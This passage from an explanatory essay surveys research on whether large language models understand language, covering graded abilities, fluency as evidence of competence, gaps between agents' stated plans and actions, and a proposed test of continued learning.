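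This principle is sound, but it could excuse anything if applied without restraint. If distraction explains a model's failure, the model should succeed once the distraction is gone, and researchers can test this.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces many of these disputes to the assumption that a mind either has a cognitive ability at the human level or lacks it entirely. On that assumption, a model's failure at one kind of task that people can do would prove that it lacked the ability. If abilities come in degrees, the same failure shows only that the model has less of the ability or a different form of it. The paper concludes that it is too early to dismiss the possibility that language models understand, which is a much weaker claim than saying that they do.

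The case for competence is strongest for abilities that consist mainly in doing something well. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that a five-year-old can be a highly competent speaker without being able to explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. In its comparison, people's ratings of how meaningful GPT-5's sentences were did not differ significantly from their ratings of sentences by human writers. Similarly, Shieber says it would be silly to claim that a man who had spoken perfect Italian for an hour was only pretending to be fluent.

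Other abilities are harder to infer from what a system says. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that small changes to a test can cause models to make mistakes, and that what they say is sometimes inconsistent with what they do as agents. A model that describes a good plan may not follow it, so a written plan is poor evidence that the model can carry it out.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates competence at tasks from agency and experience. It says current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, including systematic generalization and multi-step reasoning, but lack bodies, a stable internal state and the ability to keep learning during use. On this account, broad competence is evidence that a model can do tasks, but doesn't show that it has goals of its own or feels anything. Examiners can test directly for continued learning,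 unlike goals or feelings. They could teach a system an invented skill, let it work on other things for a month, and then check whether it still had the skill without notes or a reminder.
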